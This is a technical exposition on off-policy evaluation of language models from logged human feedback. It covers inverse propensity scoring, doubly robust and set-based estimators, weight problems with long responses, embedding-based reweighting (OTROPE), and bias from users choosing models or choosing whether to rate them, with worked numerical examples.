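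The method assumes that the predictions are right on average for the responses the new model would give. The log is poorly suited to learning such predictions, because most of its records are of responses that the old model favoured. Suppose the predictor correctly gives 0.6 for A but wrongly gives 0.7 for B. The direct method then returns $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.68$, and the new model looks barely better than the old one. More data will not help if the predictor is too simple to represent what people like about B.

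### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) predicts nothing. It relies on multiplying and dividing by the old model's probability:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y).$$

The left side is an average over the new model's responses. The right side is an average over the old model's responses, with each one multiplied by an importance weight. The log is a sample of the old model's responses, so the estimate is

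$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

where $r_i$ is the recorded feedback. Records of A get a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and records of B get $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The estimate is $(0.25 \times 480 + 4 \times 188)/1000 = 0.872$.

IPS needs overlap, which means the old model must have had some chance of giving every response the new one would give. If the old model had only shown A, all 1,000 records would have a weight of 0.2 and IPS would return 0.12, which would be correct only if everybody disapproved of B. IPS also needs the old model's probabilities, which nobody has for a log of human-written reviews. Finally, the choice of response must not depend on anything outside the prompt that also affects the feedback. Confounded logs don't meet this condition.

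The estimate is also sensitive to chance. If the old model had happened to show B 220 times instead of 200, with the same approval rates, IPS would give 0.944. The weights would then add up to 1,075 instead of 1,000. Dividing the weighted total by this sum instead of by $n$ gives 0.878, which is much closer to the truth. This self-normalised version has a small bias in small samples but usually varies less.

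### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the log to estimate how wrong it is:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

For A, the predictor's estimate was 480 approvals and people gave 480, so there is nothing to correct. For B, its estimate was 140 and people gave 188. Each of the 48 extra approvals has a weight of 4, so together they add $192/1000 = 0.192$ to the direct method's 0.68, which restores 0.872.

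If the predictions are right, the errors in the correction average to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted predictions in the correction cancel the direct method on average, which leaves plain IPS. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, worked out what happens when both are wrong. If the developer believes the old model's probabilities were $\hat\pi_0$, the bias is

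$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\big(\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)\right].$$

This multiplies the two errors, so if each is around 10%, the bias is around 1%. The table shows the effect in the worked case when the developer wrongly believes the old model gave A and B equally often. IPS is the special case where every prediction is zero.

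| Predictions | Direct method | Doubly robust, correct probabilities | Doubly robust, wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for A, 0.94 for B | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B | 0.680 | 0.872 | 0.757 |
| 0 for both (IPS) | 0 | 0.872 | 0.493 |

The correction also makes the estimate less variable, because large weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole labels. With correct weights, the standard error in this case is about 0.048 for IPS and 0.018 for the doubly robust estimator, even with the wrong prediction for B. The analysis by Dudík and colleagues requires the predictor to be fitted on different records from those used for the correction. A predictor that has memorised the log makes no errors on it, so the correction would be zero.

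Leaving out the weights is unsafe. Xiang and colleagues discuss prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's scores by its average error on a set of human labels. Here that average is 0.048, so the method would return 0.728. That error was measured on the old model's responses, so the correction is right only if the judge has the same average error on the new model's responses.

Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine classification datasets. For each example, they kept the feedback for one randomly chosen class and hid the rest. They then estimated a classifier's error rate from the remaining feedback and compared it with the true rate on the full data. Over 500 repetitions, IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, the direct method had a much larger bias, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than IPS. The conditions favored weighting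 because there were at most 26 options, the logging policy chose among them uniformly, and the researchers knew its probabilities exactly.

### Overlap and the effective sample

Overlap is a matter of degree. In the worked case a fifth of the log carries four fifths of the weight, so 1,000 records say less about the new model than 1,000 fresh labels would. A common measure is the effective sample size, which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends checking before trusting an estimate:

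$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.25^2 + 200 \times 4^2} \approx 308.$$

If the two models were identical, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. If the old model had shown B only 1% of the time, the effective sample size would be about 16. The overlap condition would still hold and IPS would still be right on average, but most of the estimate would come from the ten records that showed B.

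Real cases can be worse than that. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used the records of 500 patients to score a language model that chose treatments. The effective sample size was 2.1 patients, and one patient supplied 63% of the total weight. Each patient's weight was a product of ratios over a series of decisions. The weights of long responses concentrate in the same way because each is a product of ratios over tokens.

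The formula is only a rule of thumb for the number of fresh samples from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces it to a 1992 report and lists the approximations behind it. The formula uses only the weights, but the true number also depends on the feedback and the estimator. In the worked case, plain IPS is about as precise as 49 fresh labels and the self-normalised version about as precise as 529, but the formula gives 308 for both.

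The effective sample size can also miss a complete failure. When the old model only ever shows A, all the weights equal 0.2, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000 while IPS returns 0.12. The average weight reveals the problem because it is 0.2 when it should be close to 1. A developer should therefore check both numbers. A developer who still controls the logging policy can avoid much of the trouble by making sure it gives no plausible response a tiny probability.

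### Scoring ranked lists

Preference logs usually contain comparisons rather than approvals, so Bhargava and colleagues adapted the three estimators to them. In their setting, each prompt has $L$ candidate responses. A model draws a list of $K$ of them without replacement, and a person ranks that list by preference. The model scores 1 if its first response is the person's favourite and 0 otherwise, so its value is the probability that the two match.

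This value measures something different from approval. Suppose the lists in the running example contain both responses, and 60% of people put A first. The old model's value is then $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$ and the new model's is 0.44, even though the new model has the higher approval rate, 0.872 to 0.668. When $K$ is smaller than $L$, the model's responses are also compared only with one another, so a model that draws two equally good answers scores 0.5, the same as a model that draws two equally bad ones.

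Let $\pi(A \mid x)$ be the probability that the model draws the list $A$. Each pick comes from the responses that are left, as in the Plackett–Luce model, but with the model's own probabilities in place of $\exp r$. For a list of two responses, $a_1$ and then $a_2$, this gives

$$\pi(a_1 \mid x) \times \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid x)}{1 - \pi(a_1 \mid x)}.$$

The direct method fits a Plackett–Luce model to the rankings and predicts how often the new model's first response would win. IPS weights each logged list by $\pi(A \mid x)/\pi_0(A \mid x)$, and the doubly robust estimator combines the two as before. Seven candidates have 5,040 possible orders, so two models can easily give the same list very different probabilities, which can make the weights extreme.

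Much of that difference is irrelevant. Bhargava and colleagues assume that people's rankings depend on which responses are in the list but not on the order in which the model produced them. Someone who ranked A and B has told us their favourite, whichever the old model put first. Their SetIPS estimator therefore ignores the logged order:

$$\hat V_{\text{SetIPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\nu(S_i \mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i \mid x_i)}\;\pi(a_i^* \mid S_i, x_i).$$

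Here $S_i$ is the set of responses in the list, and $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are the probabilities that the new and old models draw that set, in any order. The last factor is the probability that the new model puts the person's favourite $a_i^*$ first, given that it drew the set. SetDR adds a predictor in the usual way. The assumption fails if people tend to favour the first response they see, unless someone shuffles the list before showing it.

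The weight of a set is the average of the weights of its ordered lists, counted as often as the old model produces them, and an average varies less than the things averaged. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the exact saving when the feedback $r$ does not depend on order. Switching from lists to sets lowers the variance of each term by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w \mid S)\big],$$

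where $w$ is the weight of the ordered list. The saving is large when the two models draw similar sets in different orders.

When every candidate is in the list ($K = L$), only one set is possible. Both models draw it with probability 1, so every SetIPS weight equals 1. In the running example, the IPS weights are 0.25 for the list that starts with A and 4 for the list that starts with B, and they average $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1$. With 1,000 rankings, the standard error falls from 0.033 for IPS to 0.009 for SetIPS. The overlap problem remains for text, because the estimate measures how well the new model would choose among the logged candidates, not how good the responses it writes itself would be.

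SetIPS has a mistake when $K$ is smaller than $L$. Bhargava and colleagues calculate its last factor by dividing the favourite's probability by the total probability of the set. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the list contains the first two, their formula gives the first candidate a $0.5/0.6 \approx 83\%$ chance of heading the list. The model draws the first candidate and then the second with probability $0.5 \times 0.1/0.5 = 0.1$, and draws them in the other order with probability $0.1 \times 0.5/0.9 \approx 0.056$, so the true chance is $0.1/0.156 \approx 64\%$. The proof that SetIPS is unbiased therefore holds only for $K = L$, unless the developer replaces the formula with the exact ratio of list probabilities.

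Set probabilities are also laborious to compute, since a set of seven responses has 5,040 orders. Xie and colleagues add up the probabilities of subsets instead, starting from the empty set:

$$\nu(S \mid x) = \sum_{a \in S}\nu(S \setminus \{a\} \mid x)\;\pi(a \mid x, S \setminus \{a\}).$$

A set of seven items has only 128 subsets. The shortcut works only if the model's next choice depends on which items it has already picked, but not on their order. This holds for the lists here, but not for a language model that writes a list with its own earlier items as part of its input.

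### Tests on synthetic data and on Nectar

Bhargava and colleagues first tested the estimators on synthetic problems with seven candidates and averaged the results over 50 runs. They added noise to the true preferences to make the logging policy, so it was already good, then added more noise to that policy to make five target policies per run. When the predictor had the right form, SetDR had the smallest error and the ordinary doubly robust estimator came second. IPS did worst when the lists contained all seven candidates, a case in which SetIPS needs no weights.

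They then made the predictor worse by adding noise to its features. The direct method became worse than the IPS estimators, while the doubly robust estimators degraded less. With a fixed amount of noise and lists of more than four responses, SetIPS ranked second.

A developer choosing between models may only need to know which is better. An estimator can be tested on this by counting the pairs of policies it puts in the wrong order. SetDR was among the best on this test throughout, and the direct method was among the best when the predictor had the right form. A bias that affects all the policies equally doesn't change their ranking, so the direct method is more reasonable for picking the better model than for reporting a score.

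The second test used Nectar, a public dataset, with 500 prompts and seven responses to each. The researchers computed each response's probability under two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, treated Phi-3 as the logging policy, and evaluated mixtures that ranged from pure Phi-3 to pure Llama 3. SetIPS did best for lists of more than two responses, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, whose results were nearly identical. IPS did worst at every list length. The direct method worked well for lists of two because the better response won only about half the time for most prompts, so predicting 0.5 was nearly right and weighting only added noise.

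This test is weaker evidence about real logs than it looks. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the responses came from various models, including GPT-4. An experimenter can use Phi-3's probabilities to draw lists from seven stored responses, which guarantees that the weights are correct. But a developer who weighted the original log by those probabilities would be using the wrong logging policy, because Phi-3 did not write the responses. The rankings also came from GPT-4 rather than people. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, describes Nectar as a "GPT-4 labeled ranking dataset". The test therefore shows that the reweighting works on text when the logging probabilities are known, but it involves no disagreement between people.

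### Averages, groups and smaller samples

All of these estimators return a population average. Better weights or predictions make that average more accurate but do not reveal who gains and who loses. To learn that, a developer has to split the records by person or group and estimate each value separately. The worked case splits as follows if the log records groups:

| | Records | Old model's value | New model's value | Effective sample |
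|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.668 | 0.872 | 308 |
| Group 1 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 185 |
| Group 2 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 123 |

The average rises by 0.204, but group 1 is slightly worse off. With IPS, the standard error of group 1's change is about 0.059, as large as the loss of 0.06 itself, so a log of this size could easily fail to show it. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, give a general bound. For feedback between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimated change is at most

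$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Gao and colleagues chose teaching policies for students on a probability course by dividing earlier students into groups and estimating each policy's value within each group. One group had only 45 students. If the weights were as uneven as in the worked case, those records would have an effective sample size of about 14, and the bound on the standard error would be 0.22. The researchers added synthetic records from a model fitted to each group, which reduces the noise but makes the estimate depend on that model, much as the direct method depends on its predictor.

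A personalised policy makes the difference between groups larger. Suppose the new model gave A to everyone in group 1 and B to everyone in group 2. Only records where the old model gave the same response would count, which is 480 of group 1's 600 but only 80 of group 2's 400. The old model rarely gave B to group 2, which served that group badly and left little evidence about how well B would work for them.

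Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, found a conflict of this kind in a log from a health-coaching chatbot. They scored policies for two decisions, which tool to use and whether to answer briefly or in detail, rather than weighting whole responses. With so few options, hardly any weights were extreme. On a combined measure of user ratings and tool success, always using a tool scored 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, always using a tool lowered both ratings and tool success. The log had only 280 rated turns from seven people in four groups, so at least one group had at most one member. The study illustrates well why to split the estimates by group, but it is too small to establish who was harmed.

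Splitting by individual is even harder because each person made few comparisons. With weights like those in the worked case, the median annotator's 67 comparisons in Community Alignment give an effective sample size of about 21, and the median annotator's 19 in PRISM give about 6.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) recommends partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and further when the group has less data. Suppose a small group's estimated value is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, the overall value is 0.87, and groups typically differ from it by about 0.10. The usual formula gives the group's own estimate a weight of $0.10^2/(0.10^2 + 0.20^2) = 0.2$, so the pooled estimate is about 0.80. This is the better guess for a typical group, but if a small group's preferences really are unusual,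 it hides the group's low value. A developer who cares about the worst-off group should therefore report the unpooled estimate and its standard error as well.

Groups that a developer finds in the log itself need extra care. Bi and colleagues warn that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to find by chance, and that using the same data to find groups and estimate their values exaggerates the differences between them. A developer who infers types with a method such as EM-DPO should estimate their values on records from other annotators, which further reduces each effective sample.

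## Why do these estimates go wrong on real text logs?

The largest importance weight in the worked case was 4, because there were only two responses and both models gave each a reasonable probability. A real response can be hundreds of tokens long, and small differences between two models compound with every token. People also often choose which model to use and whether to rate it. Both choices can depend on what they like, and reweighting responses cannot fix that.

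### Weights multiply with length

Suppose the new model gives every token in a response a slightly higher probability than the old model did. The weight of the whole response is then:

| Length in tokens | 1% higher per token | 5% higher per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 17,000 |
| 500 | 145 | $4 \times 10^{10}$ |

If every token were 1% less probable instead, a 500-token response would have a weight of about 0.007.

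In practice, the ratio is above 1 for some tokens and below 1 for others. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, worked out how much the weight $w$ of a response of $T$ tokens then varies. If the ratios at different positions are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+\chi_t^2\big) - 1,$$

where $\chi_t^2$ is the variance of the ratio at position $t$ under the old model. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by 10%, each $\chi_t^2$ is 0.01. Over 500 tokens the variance is about 144, and 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 7. Over 100 tokens, the effective sample size would be about 370. In training, Zhang and colleagues reduce this variance by weighting the update for each token only by the ratios up to that token. Evaluation can't use this shortcut, because a single rating for a response depends on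 all of its tokens.

The average weight should be 1, but in the 500-token case the median is only about 0.08, and a few huge weights make up the difference. A log may contain none of them. Xiang and colleagues showed this in a simulation with numerical responses instead of text. When the two policies were furthest apart, the average weight was practically zero in nearly all of 200 simulated logs, so IPS returned about 0, although the true value was about 11.4. The doubly robust estimator did no better, because weights near zero made its correction negligible and left the direct method's error in place. Since the runs gave nearly the same wrong answer, a developer who judged the estimate by its spread would have thought it very precise.

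*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested importance weights on text, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the log, first with ordinary weights and then with weights smoothed to rise or fall steadily with an automatic judge's score.

| Target policy | Ordinary weights | Smoothed weights |
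|---|---|---|
| Same model and instructions, different random seed | 26% | 99% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82% |
| A deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 85% |

The first row should be 100% even without smoothing, because the two policies are identical. The researchers computed the probabilities by passing stored responses back through the model, and the results didn't match the probabilities from when the responses were generated. They suspect differences in how the software splits text into tokens and randomness in the service that runs the model. A developer can therefore get the importance weights wrong even with the right model. Errors also arise when developers have to estimate the logging probabilities. In Ozolcer and Bae's health-coaching log, the estimated chance that the chatbot would use a tool was off by about 16 percentage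 points on average.

Smoothing made the weights more even but did not make the estimates useful. With smoothed weights, IPS ranked pairs of models correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that nearly equal weights keep the estimate for any target close to the average rating in the log. The researchers blame coverage, since only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what the three different targets would typically write. But by their own formula, this shortage raises the smallest possible standard error by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1, out of a total of 24 to 61. Most of the rest comes from uneven weights among the responses that do resemble the target's.

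A version of the direct method that scored fresh responses with a calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly, and the best doubly robust estimator did no better. GPT-5 provided the reference labels, so the test measured the effects of text length and faulty probabilities but not the effect of disagreement between people.

### Clipping, self-normalisation and length normalisation

There are three common ways to tame large weights. Clipping replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights, as described earlier. Length normalisation takes a root of the weight, so that a long response counts no more than a short one with the same average ratio per token:

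$$s(x,y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Applied to the worked case, with A and B each 500 tokens long, they give:

| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimate | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 0.25 | 4 | 0.872 | 308 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.496 | 424 |
| Clipped at 2, then self-normalised | 0.25 | 2 | 0.827 | 424 |
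| Length-normalised | 0.997 | 1.003 | 0.667 | 1,000 |

The new model's true value is 0.872 and the old model's is 0.668. Each kind of taming raises the effective sample size, but none of the tamed estimates is as accurate as the original. The length-normalised estimate has the largest effective sample size, but it almost exactly equals the old model's value.

When feedback is never negative, clipping can lower an IPS estimate but never raise it, because it removes weight without adding it elsewhere. It does little harm if few weights reach the cap. In Ozolcer and Bae's policies, which choose among a few options, a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of the weights. When the weight is computed over a whole response, it reaches 50 after 393 tokens if the new model gives each token a 1% higher probability than the logging model did, and after 81 tokens if the probability is 5% higher. The cap then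 applies mainly to long responses that the new model favours, which are the most informative about it.

Self-normalisation keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded feedback, but if one weight is far larger than the others, the estimate is effectively that record's rating. Self-normalised IPS with ordinary weights ordered only 38% of pairs correctly in *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

Length normalisation is popular in training because it is meant to improve stability. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO, 2025) uses the score $s$ in place of the full weight, and POPE builds its estimates from length-normalised probabilities. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) reports measurements in which the full products became very large during training, especially for long responses. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) shows that the normalised score equals the old model's perplexity on the response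 divided by the new model's. Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

But the score is no longer a ratio of probabilities, so the proof that IPS is right on average does not apply. That proof works because multiplying $\pi_0$ by $\pi/\pi_0$ gives $\pi$. Multiplying by $s$ instead gives

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1-1/|y|}\;\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

For a 500-token response, the estimate multiplies the old model's probability raised to the power 0.998 by the new model's raised to the power 0.002. These products reflect almost entirely the old model, and they don't generally add up to one over all responses. The error also depends on length. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two responses with the same average log-ratio per token get the same score, even if their lengths differ. If the new model's probability is 1% higher per token, a 50-token response and a 500-token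 response both score 1.01, although their true weights are 1.6 and 145.

The score can be a reasonable approximation of the true weight when the two models are nearly identical. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) bounds the gap between them in terms of the average log-ratio per token and the length of the response. To keep the gap below about 0.1 over 500 tokens, the average log-ratio must be below roughly 0.0002. GSPO operates near this range because it trains on responses from a version of the model only a few updates old. According to the practical training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), GSPO's published clipping range is on the order of 0.0001 either side of 1, compared with 0.2 for the ratio of a single token. A 500-token response at the edge of that range has a true weight of about 1.05. Logs from a different model or from human authors are not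 this close to the model being trained.

### OTROPE: matching responses by meaning

Importance weighting treats two wordings of the same answer as unrelated responses. If the new model always rewords B, the log may contain no record of its exact response, although it contains 200 ratings of nearly the same text. OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, compares meanings instead of probabilities. It needs a log with human labels, a set of unlabelled responses from the new model to similar prompts, and an automatic judge. It works as follows:

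1. Have the judge score every response, both old and new.
2. Convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Measure the distance from every logged response to every new one.
4. Give the logged responses weights $w_i$ that are non-negative, add up to one, and make the weighted log match the new responses as closely as possible.
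5. Average the judge's scores over the new responses, then add a weighted average of the judge's errors on the logged ones.

With $n$ logged responses and $N$ new ones, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big),$$

where a tilde marks the new model's prompts and responses. This is the doubly robust formula with different weights.

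The fourth step uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, measured here by distance in the embedding. Because the weights are free to vary, the exact solution passes each new response's share, $1/N$, to the nearest logged response. In practice the researchers solve a smoothed version, which is easier to compute and can spread a share over several neighbours.

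In the worked case, a fifth of the new model's responses are A and the rest are B, so the records of A get a total weight of 0.2 and those of B get 0.8. If the judge's scores for B are 0.24 too low, as the earlier predictor's were, and the records of B are weighted equally, the correction is $0.8 \times 0.24 = 0.192$. The doubly robust estimator made the same correction, but OTROPE does so without needing either model's probabilities.

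Xiang and colleagues proved that the estimate converges on the true value as both sets grow, under two main conditions. The logged responses must cover every region of the embedding where the new model's responses fall. The judge's error must also depend on a response only through its embedding, and change gradually between nearby points. Xiang and colleagues also proved that the estimate converges even with poor weights if the judge's largest error on any response shrinks to zero. The weights only need to be non-negative and add up to one, because the correction then can't be larger than that error.

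The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. The error is at most of the order of

$$N^{-1/2} + n^{-1/d_0} + N^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding and $d_0$ is the number that the logged responses effectively fill. The researchers estimated $d_0$ at about 24 on Chatbot Arena. Halving the middle term would then take $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as many human labels. The formula is an upper limit and real errors can be much smaller, but the theorem gives little assurance about a log of ordinary size.

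The experiments are more encouraging. Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer a target model's responses to those of a pool of opponents. For the two Chatbot Arena targets, the log contained 1,600 labelled responses from Koala-13B, an older open model. The third target came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and its log contained responses from three open models. The judge combined five small language models. The table gives the average error over ten runs.

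| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 0.755 | 0.607 | 0.843 |
| Error of IPS | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Error of doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Error of prediction-powered inference | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Error of OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| Error of DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

OTROPE had the smallest error for all three targets, and it beat a much larger judge used without human labels. It needed both the judge and the labels. On a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses and human-written ones, the error was 0.256 with the small judges alone, 0.258 with the reweighted human labels alone, and 0.071 with both. The researchers did not have the models' probabilities, so they estimated the importance weights with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' responses apart. The results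 therefore don't show how OTROPE compares with IPS or the doubly robust estimator when those use exact weights.

The accuracy of these estimates depends heavily on the embedding. In the main experiments, the researchers compressed it to 128 dimensions. When they used 64 instead, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, barely better than prediction-powered inference at 0.080. Yet a crude embedding based on word counts gave an error of 0.006, so more detail about meaning does not always help. The embedding needs to separate responses on which the judge makes different errors, and a developer cannot easily check in advance whether it does. In the simulations, the researchers supplied the direction that determined the ratings, which a developer would not know. An embedding might also place "take 5 mg" very close to "take 50 mg", although people should rate those answers very differently.

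The coverage condition can also fail. On Chatbot Arena, the new responses were about as close to the logged responses as to one another. On RewardBench 2, 94% of the new responses were more than twice as far from the nearest logged response as from the nearest other new one, and the errors were larger, as expected. OTROPE makes overlap easier to achieve, but it can't correct the judge on a kind of response that nobody has rated.

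### When users choose the model

In a log from everyday use, the ratings themselves may be untrustworthy, whereas in the cases so far only the mix of responses was wrong. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study users who pick a model for reasons that also affect how they judge it, which statisticians call confounding. For example, someone who likes short summaries may choose a model known for brevity and then rate it highly.

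Suppose two equally large groups of readers choose between a concise model and a thorough one, and 90% of each group choose the model they prefer.

| | Concise model | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among readers who like brevity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Approval among readers who like detail | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average if everyone used the model | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average in the log | 0.84 | 0.69 |

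The log makes the concise model look much better, although the thorough one would please more people. A larger log would produce the same wrong estimate with a narrower margin of error. Importance weights don't help, because they correct for how often each response appears, not for who rated it. A developer can't detect the error from the log, because it would look the same if all readers approved of the concise model 84% of the time and the thorough one 69% of the time.

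Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with two other sources: a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and a store of prompts on which the developer can rerun each model. In the experiment, half of the concise model's ratings come from each group, so they average 0.60. From these ratings the developer learns a scoring rule $r^*(x,y)$, the average rating that all kinds of users would give response $y$ to prompt $x$. The value of model $a$ on that prompt is then

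$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim a(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

The developer reruns the model, scores its responses with $r^*$, and averages the scores over prompts. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this gives the right answer however badly confounded the log is, because their proof doesn't use the log. The log serves only to reduce noise in the estimate of $r^*$.

Random assignment does most to prevent bias, because with it the plain average of the randomised ratings for any model in the experiment would already be correct on average. Rerunning the models lets ratings of one model's responses help to score another's, and it provides many more responses without requiring more ratings.

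The proof has several other requirements:

- The rerun must produce what the model would have written in use, and the experiment must cover responses of that kind.
- A given user must rate a given response in the same way in the log and in the experiment.
- The model must affect the rating only through its response, which fails if users see a prestigious name and rate it more generously.
- The user's hidden preferences must not affect the response except through the recorded prompt.
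- The prompts in the experiment must represent those the developer cares about.

The fourth requirement rules out most long conversations, in which users steer the model with each reply. The result therefore applies to single responses.

### Six ways to use a confounded log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six families of estimators that differ in how far they rely on the log. Their main test used 48 news articles and 20 systems that summarise them. Each estimator recommended a system for each article, and its regret was the average loss in quality compared with the best system. They ran the test in 48 settings, varying the strength of confounding, the amount of each kind of data and the rule for scoring summaries. In the table, excess regret is relative to the best family in each setting.

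| Estimator | How it uses the log | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits one predictor to both sources; the experiment decides how much the log counts | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses only the log | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Ignores the log | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Fits a predictor to the log, then corrects it with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits a predictor to the log, then corrects it with both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
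| Representation-EXP | Takes features from the log, then fits ratings to the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Cross-validated causal inference (CVCI) did best overall, but EXP-Only matched it with a modest experiment. With 2,000 log records and the simpler scoring rule, EXP-Only's regret fell from 0.0170 with 20 randomised ratings to 0.0121 with 200, while CVCI's was 0.0128 in both cases.

OBS-Only did surprisingly well for a method that the theory warns against. Confounding evidently did not change many recommendations in this benchmark. Estimates from a log can be wrong about every system's value and still rank the best system first, if the errors are similar for all of them.

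In a second test, on fixes for software bugs, the ranking of the families changed with the definition of quality, though most of the gaps between them were small. Representation-EXP was among the best when quality depended mainly on the size and focus of a fix, which its features described well. When the weight on whether the fix worked was above about 0.25, the estimators that used the log's ratings did better.

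The doubly robust correction often made the estimates worse. With 100 to 800 randomised ratings, it lowered the average error of OBS-Only's estimates of each system's value from 0.048 to 0.039, but raised EXP-Only's from 0.084 to 0.161. With 20 systems assigned equally often, each randomised rating has a weight of 20 in the correction for its system, so a few unusual ratings can add more error than the correction removes by reducing bias.

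These rankings are weak evidence about real services. The summaries and bug fixes were real, but Jin and Syrgkanis created the user types and drew both the logs and the experiments from stored results. An automatic judge scored the summaries. The theorem is the stronger contribution, and it is a good reason for developers to assign models at random for at least a small share of traffic.

### Who votes, and on what

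Even when users don't choose the model, they usually choose whether to rate it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 5% of them vote, while 20% of the 300 dissatisfied users vote. The log then contains 35 approvals and 60 disapprovals, so its approval rate is 37% even though 70% of users are satisfied.

Ozolcer and Bae found that the rated turns in their health-coaching log were not a random sample. Given one rated and one unrated turn, their model identified the rated one about 71% of the time, and they used its predictions to weight the ratings. This is inverse propensity scoring again, with the chance of a rating in place of the chance of a response. It works if recorded facts, such as the time of day or the length of the conversation, explain why some people leave ratings. If satisfaction itself is the reason, as in the example, the correction fails, because the log doesn't show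 how satisfied the people who never left ratings were. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would help if most of them answer.

A response's position also affects how many votes it gets. If 5% of readers vote for each of two reviews, but 2,000 people see the first and 200 see the second, the counts are 100 and 10. A website that sorts reviews by votes then widens the gap, because the leading review keeps its place and gains more readers. Order can also affect comparisons. Suppose people choose A 65% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. If A is always shown first, the log overstates its support by 5 percentage points, while shuffling the order gives the right average of 60%. Jin and Syrgkanis cite studies that found that automatic judges are affected by order and favor longer answers and their own writing. To measure order effects among human voters, a developer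 needs a log of what each person saw and in what order.

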